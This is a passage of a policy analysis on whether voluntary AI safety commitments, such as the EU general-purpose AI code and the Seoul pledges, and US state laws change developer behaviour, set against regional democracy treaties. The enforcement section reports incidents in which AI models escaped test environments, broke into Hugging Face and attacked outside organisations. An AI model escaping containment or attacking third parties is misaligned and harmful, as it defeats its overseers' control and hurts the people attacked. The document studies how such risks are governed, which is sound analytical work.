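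Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which it supported, and objected that the rest would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Neither company appears to have changed its position by June 2026, when *MÖVE* (2026), a German study of language models for public administration, described both in the same terms. Chinese developers had also not signed by the start of 2026.

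xAI's choice fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that parties prefer commitments that ask for little change. It had already published a draft safety framework before the code existed, whereas the copyright chapter affects how a company collects its training data. Meta's refusal is harder to read in this way, because it had a safety framework too.

### What signing changes

A signatory can follow the code to show that it complies with the AI Act. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, which makes the Commission's demands more predictable. The Act also lets the Commission take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

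*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), among others, describes the benefit of following the code as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company that follows it is obeying the law. The Act reserves that term for companies that follow official European technical standards. Until those standards are available, companies can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but a company that signs it without following it gains little protection.

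A non-signatory has to show the Commission that it complies with the AI Act by other adequate means. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with those in the code, and warn that it may receive more requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers before the AI Office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The code has thus become the standard even for companies that rejected it. By refusing to sign, Meta kept the right to argue that a particular measure exceeds the Act, but it can still expect its own measures to be compared with the code's.

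### What the published documents show

Outsiders cannot check most of what signatories do, because the companies report it to the AI Office rather than to the public. The main exception is the summary of training content, which the Act requires companies to publish using a Commission template that is separate from the code. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

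In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none, although several of these companies had released new models (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Four of the six had signed the whole code. Google and OpenAI told reporters they were still working out what the rules required.

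The researchers did find summaries from four smaller developers and a similar file from Microsoft that was not labeled as a summary. They scored all five documents against up to 242 items.

| Developer | Signed the code | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | No | 93% | 97% |
| SpeakLeash (Poland) | No | 88% | 71% |
| Bria AI | Yes | 87% | 95% |
| Hugging Face | No | 83% | 86% |
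| Microsoft | Yes | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft's score is partly unfair because it is based on Phi-4, a 2024 model whose summary is not due until 2027. Even so, signing the code did not predict whether an organization published a summary. The three organizations that published without signing all develop open models and had less to hide from competitors or copyright holders.

The missing summaries are also evidence on whether legal force changes conduct. The duty to publish them became binding in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for another year, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Nearly six months into that year, the largest developers had apparently not published a single summary. Without enforcement, the legal duty did no better than many of the voluntary commitments.

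Two broader studies score documentation in general. The German study covered 39 models, 18 of them from signatories, and gave signatories a mean score of 27.6 against 26.3 for the rest. Signatories scored clearly higher on describing how to use and deploy a model (63 percent against 47), but lower on training data (45 against 51) and on computing power and energy (6 against 17). The researchers suggest that this is because more of the non-signatories release their models' weights, which requires some documentation. All 18 signatory models come from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, so the comparison provides little evidence about the other signatories.

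*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main model. Averaged across its 15 main categories, the seven full signatories scored 51 percent, the five non-signatories 36 percent and xAI, a partial signatory, 17 percent. Most of the full signatories' lead comes from IBM (93 percent) and Writer (69 percent); the other five average 38 percent. IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, and such companies disclose more, according to the index. AI21 Labs, which also sells to businesses, scored 64 percent without signing. Every model in the index came out before the code did, so the gap reflects which companies chose to sign more than any effect of signing.

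### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to correct a problem and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €300 million, half the maximum under the Digital Services Act.

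The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The powers over general-purpose models still began on the original date.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the office had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including those that had not published a training summary. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many companies had by then supplied only sketchy information about their data,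 or none. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

The AI Office faced a harder case that summer after two incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations. Both companies had signed the code, including its promises on security and loss of control. The incidents show that signing the code does not guarantee containment, but the code may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without it.

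The Commission's language became sharper in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the providers should "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient and had sent both companies requests about the incidents (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, relaying a Euronews report). The Commission was also drafting rules of procedure for fines. It has five years to impose a fine, and under the draft each of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

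By 6 December the Commission had opened no formal case. Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January, but its spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months without a case is not long by EU standards, since the investigation of X under the Digital Services Act took two years to produce a fine.

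Any case would also face a legal obstacle, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese legal commentator, argues that this makes it unclear whether the duties on testing, incident reporting and security covered the escaped models. Lawyers in Europe have raised the same doubt. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

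Signatories to the code's safety chapter agree to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If the Act does not cover unreleased models, the promise is purely voluntary before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic could break it without breaking the law. A case would show how far the Commission can enforce a part of the code that may go further than the Act.

Monitoring is also weaker than the powers suggest. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. The AI Office has since opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, which should make it less dependent on what developers choose to report.

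### Three American state laws

Three US states now legally require the safety frameworks that companies first published voluntarily. California's SB 53 came first, and the others build on it.

| Law | In force | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours, registration with the state |
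| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, from 2028 |

SB 53 applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a framework and comply with it. Within 30 days of any material change, they must publish the new version and a justification. This rule targets silent edits like those xAI made in 2025. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is a small sum for a company of that size.

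Anthropic published a long explanation when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months by then and already required some explanation, so the publication is weaker evidence of good faith than it first appeared. The law still lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act covers developers of the same size. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed $10 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's before signing it. The signed law kept the shorter reporting deadline.

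The Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual outside audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It also explicitly covers model development. But Huxiu's analysis finds that the main disclosure duties in the American laws depend on deployment. The laws reach models inside the company only indirectly, through assessments of the risks of internal use and, in Illinois, through the audits. American regulators would therefore face some of the same difficulty as the Commission if a model escaped during testing.

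### Whether the voluntary texts helped the law or weakened it

One reading of this record is that voluntary texts help lead to law, as the Lomé Declaration did for the African Union's treaties on coups. EU governments gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, so the Act's duties do not come from the developers' commitments. But several companies had published safety frameworks before work began on the EU code and California's SB 53, and both texts made such a document their central requirement. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, arguing in part that it would formalize what leading developers already did.

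The Digital Omnibus supports this reading too. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules largely because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The code for general-purpose models was only about two months late, and enforcement began on time. A workable voluntary text seems to have made it harder to argue for delay, though lobbying and the wider scope of the high-risk rules also help explain the difference.

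On the other reading, voluntary texts delay the law and let companies write it. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to undergo yearly audits. The less demanding law he signed a year later was closer to what the companies were already doing. This is only partial evidence of delay, because Newsom said he objected to the bill regulating models by size instead of by how risky their use was, and he did not argue that voluntary commitments were enough.

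The evidence that companies shape the content is stronger. Developers took part in drafting the EU code, and campaign groups complained that the drafters gave developers better access than civil society. Under both the code and the American laws, each company also writes its own framework and decides how much risk is acceptable. Legislators require companies to have a framework, follow it and explain changes to it, but mostly let each company decide how strict it is.

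Compulsory frameworks could still become stricter if someone outside the company tests them. The AI Office can reject a signatory's risk levels as inadequate under the Act, although it has not publicly done so. Auditors start work in Illinois in 2028. If they check only whether a company has followed its own framework, companies with vague frameworks will pass more easily.

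## What the records imply for voluntary AI commitments

The newest AI rules add auditors, regulators or fines to texts that began as voluntary, and most of the older texts had none of these. Comparing the cases gives some idea of how much difference each addition makes. The last column of the table is a judgment about each text's effect.

| Text | Precision | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Exit | Measured compliance | Likely effect |
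|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-American Democratic Charter | Clear on coups, vague on slower erosion | Member governments | Loss of a seat, imposed once by 2021 | Two years' notice | About 3 of 9 attempts to reverse a breach met their goals | Small |
| African Union rule against coups | High | 15 member governments | Suspension | No suspended state has left | 8 of 9 states suspended after coups since 2020; none of the 8 held elections within six months | Clear on suspensions, small on what follows |
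| African Peer Review Mechanism | Long lists of recommendations | Panel chosen by heads of state | None | Stay a member and delay | At least 25 of 45 members reviewed; no independent count of reforms | Some on public debate, little on policy |
| American Declaration | Vague text, specific recommendations | Independent commission | Bad publicity | Reject the findings and stay | 8% of reports fully implemented, 63% partly | Small unless domestic courts act |
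| ASEAN Human Rights Declaration | Vague, with limiting clauses | Nobody | None | Not needed | No figures | Little visible |
| EU hate speech code | One numerical target | Civil society groups | Bad publicity; legal risk since 2025 | Free, but nobody has left | 40% of reports reviewed within a day in 2016, 90% in 2019, 58% in 2025 | Moderate, largely through the threat of a law |
| EU disinformation code | Vague in 2018, detailed in 2022 | The companies; auditors since 2025 | None before 2025 | Free, one commitment at a time | No comparable figure | Small |
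| Regional AI texts | Low | Working groups of officials | None | Not needed | Only counts of national strategies | Little, apart from shared wording |
| White House commitments | Mostly low | Outside researchers | None | Not needed | 53% of indicators on average | Small |
| Seoul commitments | Clear on publishing, vague on limits | Outside researchers | None | Rewrite the framework | 12 of 20 companies published one | Moderate on publishing, little on pausing |
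| EU code for general-purpose AI | Detailed, but companies set the risk levels | The AI Office | Fines under the AI Act | Comply another way | No public figure | Too early to judge |

### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

The percentages count different things. The Democratic Charter figure counts attempts by other governments to reverse a breach, and the Inter-American Commission figure counts published reports on complaints. The hate speech figure counts posts that testers reported, and the White House figure counts phrases in the text that a company's own documents satisfy. The average of 33, 8, 58 and 53 percent is 38 percent, but that number doesn't describe any signatory's compliance. Pooling the raw counts would be worse, because the 3,356 reports that hate speech testers sent in their latest round would far outnumber the nine attempts to reverse a breach of democracy.

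A low compliance rate may also reflect a strict test. The Inter-American Commission's 8 percent includes only reports that a state has carried out in full. Including partial compliance raises it to 71 percent.

Comparisons within one series, such as between two companies in the same round of testing, are safer. Across cases, readers can compare at most which kinds of promises signatories kept and under what conditions.

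### Patterns and exceptions

Signatories keep easy, visible promises more often than difficult or hidden ones. The African Union suspends governments after coups, but it has not stopped coup leaders from running for office. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, found that the number of AI companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. By the following summer, the four leading American developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

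Companies do not always take easy, visible steps either. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety test results to only 31 of them (3.6 percent), and only nine had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. Publishing existing results takes little effort, so apparently companies also need someone whose opinion matters to them to expect publication. Western companies have similar gaps where expectations are new. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Only four had their own system cards, which are developers' reports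 on a system's abilities, tests and risks, although the researchers judged 13 to have "frontier levels" of autonomy.

AI companies do sometimes take costly steps. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, according to the Future of Life Institute. The harm from a general release would have been quick, large and easy to trace to Anthropic, so the company had strong reasons of its own to hold back.

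Performance also tends to fall when outside pressure falls. Platforms removed less hate speech outside the official test rounds, and their scores dropped after the EU's platform law became certain. But more pressure does not always improve conduct. Nicaragua's government tightened its control through five years of condemnation. X always had a poor record under the hate speech code, and it stayed about the same when other platforms' scores moved sharply. Pressure seems to matter most to signatories that want something from those applying it, such as advertising, trade or a regulator's goodwill.

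Powerful parties face fewer consequences. The OAS did not invoke its Charter over events in Brazil or the United States, and the African Union excused Chad, a military partner of Western governments. Honduras in 2017 shows that a small state can also avoid consequences if a large one wants it to. Independent bodies are a partial exception. The Inter-American Commission has published more reports on the United States than on any other country, but it can only find a powerful state at fault, not penalize it. A regulator with enforcement powers can do more, as the EU did when it fined X.

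Reviews change little when nobody has to respond to them. South Africa's and Kenya's peer reviewers described serious dangers before violence broke out, and neither government acted in time. When reviews did lead to change, they mostly changed documents. South Africa's later progress reports became more candid, and Anthropic revised a risk report after METR criticized its argument. Kenya's new constitution was a larger change, but the review was probably not its main cause.

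### Whether binding force would do better

A natural response to this record is to replace voluntary texts with treaties. The best evidence on whether that would help comes from a ten-year review led by Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Canada, and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. His team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact in numbers. About 82 of them reported enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

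The treaties covered trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, and security. Only those on trade and finance consistently made measurable progress toward their aims. Poirier and Hoffman add in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with worse human rights practices and more child labor. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward and face few consequences for ignoring them. The convention's results call for caution because almost every state has joined it, leaving few non-members for comparison.

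The researchers compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with larger effects. They defined it as a specific penalty from a court, committee or other authority, such as a financial sanction or expulsion from a treaty body. Trade treaties worked with or without it. A likely reason is that a country can punish a broken trade promise by raising its own tariffs, as in Downs and colleagues' model.

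These results can be reconciled with Shelton's finding that monitoring was crucial to compliance. Shelton's cases concerned whether states kept their promises, while the review measured whether treaties changed outcomes, and monitoring may improve the first without much effect on the second. The hate speech code fits this reading, since its test stayed in place from 2016 to 2022 while the scores rose and then fell as the threat of legislation came and went.

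If the review finds no effect for a treaty, that also does not prove the treaty failed. Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers have studied many treaties too little to detect a benefit. The review covers only treaties, so it does not show how much better or worse a voluntary text would have done in the same field.

One result is more encouraging for voluntary texts. Studies that measured impact from signing found the largest effects, those that measured it from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured it from entry into force found none. The researchers conclude that negotiation changes governments more than the legal duty does, and voluntary texts are negotiated too. But governments may sign when they are already changing course, as happened with ozone-destroying chemicals.

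Small-group negotiations, particularly among fewer than about five countries, were also associated with larger effects. This is a reason to prefer narrow agreements between leading developers or their home governments over one for the whole G20.

For AI, the review suggests that binding force would help if it brought a usable penalty and would add little otherwise. The EU's training summaries point the same way. In January 2026, researchers had found none from six large developers. By the time enforcement began that August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* covered 39. If the published and missing summaries come from the same list, about two thirds of those expected existed. The lab found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. Companies probably responded more to the date fines became possible than to the date the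 duty began, although some would have published summaries anyway, given more time.

### How far developers resemble states

The small number of parties is the strongest point in favor of the comparison. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, and fewer than ten compete at the frontier, so each can watch the others closely. Their promises are public, often with a chief executive's name attached. Their reputations matter to employees, customers and regulators, and Stelling and colleagues cite research finding that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when it affects hiring or relations with regulators. Losing its best researchers to a competitor is a more immediate problem for a developer than foreign condemnation is for a government, which can rely on its army or party.

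Commercial competition weakens the comparison, because a developer that delays a model may lose customers to one that does not, whereas a government that holds the elections it promised does not lose territory to a neighbor that cancels them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow, because safety spending is a cost that competitors can avoid. Public positions in 2026 fit this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause, but none of the companies offered to stop first. According to the Future of Life Institute, their support depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under terms that others could verify.

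Developers' promises also change faster than charters do. The text of the Democratic Charter has stayed the same since 2001, while Anthropic alone has published nine versions of its safety policy. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares individual commitments across successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of the substantive changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments.

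Zhu then asked whether a reader could learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision. For 64 percent of substantive changes, a reader could not, although in about half of those cases the account mentioned the general type of commitment that had changed. Companies were less open about weakening a commitment (70 percent of changes not identifiable) than about strengthening one (52 percent). Anthropic's long explanation of its 2026 policy gave reasons for dropping the pause commitment, but a reader could not identify 58 of the revision's 86 substantive changes from it. Zhu had language models do much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

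California's law did not visibly make changes easier to identify. The share of changes that readers could not identify was 60 percent in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but Zhu offers a plausible reason for the lack of improvement. California requires companies to justify a change, and the EU code requires them to explain how and why the framework changed, but a company can do both without listing each commitment it altered.

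Outsiders also cannot see much of what developers promise to do. A coup becomes public within hours, but a model can fail a test without anyone outside the company hearing of it. Even the chain of command is hard to see. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling an executive risk officer, and the Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release over its executives' objections.

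Developers also have weaker ties to a region than its member states do, because they can sell elsewhere. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* finds that Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK, the highest overall rate of any company it studied. The threat of withholding models has since faded, and GovAI found no publicly released model that was late to or missing from either market in the first five months of 2026. The EU can set conditions that the African Union or ASEAN probably could not, because its market is too large for most developers to give up. Developers' strongest tie is to their home government. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security.

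On balance, the regional records are a better guide to what happens when a promise becomes hard to keep than to how often developers will keep easy ones. Reputation may influence companies more than it did Ortega or Myanmar's generals, but competition and secrecy weaken its influence when a promise is hardest to keep.

### Estimates for two pledges

The percentages below are judgments rather than figures from a dataset, and someone else with the same evidence could reasonably put them ten points higher or lower. They apply to leading developers that have signed a pledge of the kind described. The effect is the difference between how often these developers would keep the pledge and how often they would have done the same thing without it.

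| Pledge and conditions | Kept, percent of cases | Effect, percentage points | Cases the estimate leans on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report by release day, voluntary only | 60–85 | 5–20 | Seoul frameworks |
| With an outside checker | 70–90 | 10–25 | EU hate speech code |
| With a legal threat | 80–95 | 15–35 | EU training summaries |
| Delay after a failed test, voluntary only | 10–35 | 0–10 | African Union's ban on coup leaders; weakened pause pledges |
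| With an outside checker | 15–50 | 5–20 | African peer reviews; METR's reviews |
| With a law that enforces the company's own rules | 20–50 | 5–25 | California's SB 53 |
| With a regulator able to block the release | 50–85 | 30–60 | US order on Fable 5; EU orders on terrorist content |

A company that readily publishes reports would publish more with or without a pledge, so the figures for the two cases tend to rise and fall together. Subtracting an end of one range from an end of the other therefore doesn't give the pledge's effect.

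### Publishing a safety report before each major release

A company keeps this pledge if it publishes the results of its safety tests by the day it releases a model more capable than its previous best. The low end of the voluntary range comes from the Seoul commitments, under which 12 of 20 companies (60 percent) published a framework, a document that takes similarly little effort. The upper end reflects the practice of leading companies such as OpenAI, which published evaluations with both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The upper end is well below 100 percent because even leading companies sometimes miss the deadline. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the report it had promised the White House, as Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later, and xAI did the same with Grok 4 that July.

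Without any pledge, these companies would probably still have published a report for 50 to 75 percent of major releases. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments, and such reports help sell models to cautious customers. The Chinese figures show that not every company publishes them routinely, but those figures cannot serve directly as the baseline, because they include minor models going back to 2021 and some of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments.

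An outside checker could simply publish a list of models with and without a report, updated on each release day. The closest precedent is the hate speech code, under which the share of hate speech reports that companies reviewed in time doubled in the year after testing began. The threat of legislation caused part of that rise, so the estimated gain from a checker alone is only five to ten points.

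A legal threat would have more effect, but mainly on the number of reports. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by not following its own framework. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI's framework of May 2026 promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. OpenAI released models in June, July and September without these tiers. The company says it is confident that it complies, and that it assesses its most serious risks under an older framework. The Midas Project says the older framework does not cover loss of control.

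If the accusation is right, OpenAI's published reports left out something it had promised to include. Even under a legal threat, 40 to 75 percent is a more realistic range for a report that covers everything in the company's own framework. The range is wide because the dispute is unresolved and concerns one company.

### Delaying a release that fails a safety test

Suppose a model exceeds a limit in its developer's own framework, the safeguards are not ready, and a competitor already sells a comparable model. The developer keeps its pledge if it delays release until it has fixed the problem, without changing the limit first.

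The African Union has not enforced its ban on coup leaders standing for election since 2020, and this is the nearest parallel in which the burden falls on the party that has to act. Developers' retreat from their pause pledges also suggests low compliance. The range still starts at 10 percent instead of zero because companies sometimes hold models back for their own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The effect is so small for the same reason, since most delays under the pledge would have happened anyway because the company feared lawsuits, embarrassment or a real catastrophe. Without a competitor close behind, both the share of pledges kept and the baseline rate of delay would be higher, perhaps double.

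An outside checker raises the range only if it sees the test results before release. METR's reviews of Anthropic, for example, came too late to stop a release. A checker with early access could make it embarrassing to release the model but could not make the company wait, and the African peer reviews suggest that governments, at least, can tolerate that embarrassment. Companies may also narrow the checker's access. Zhu found that OpenAI had made its commitment to enable outside research and government access discretionary, and that its list of changes did not mention this.

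Laws differ too much for a single estimate. SB 53 lets a company loosen its own framework if it publishes its reasons. A law like this should prevent some undisclosed breaches, but it leaves the central decision with the developer, so the range rises only to 20–50 percent.

When a regulator can block a release, the developer no longer decides alone. The American order on Fable 5 took effect within days, and platforms comply with 92 percent of EU orders to remove terrorist content. Neither is an exact match. The Commerce Department acted on national security grounds, not because a model had failed its developer's test, and a terrorist video is easier to identify than a dangerous model. The regulator would also have to learn of the failed test, be willing to act against a company its government may regard as a national asset, and have jurisdiction over models used only inside the company. These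 conditions keep the upper end at 85 percent.

A few observations would change these figures substantially. If a leading developer held back a finished model for several months after a failed test while a competitor sold a similar one, the voluntary range for delays should rise by at least ten points. If a company turned out to have released a model that had failed the company's own test, and California had fined it no more than $1 million, the range for laws that enforce a company's own rules should fall to roughly the voluntary level.
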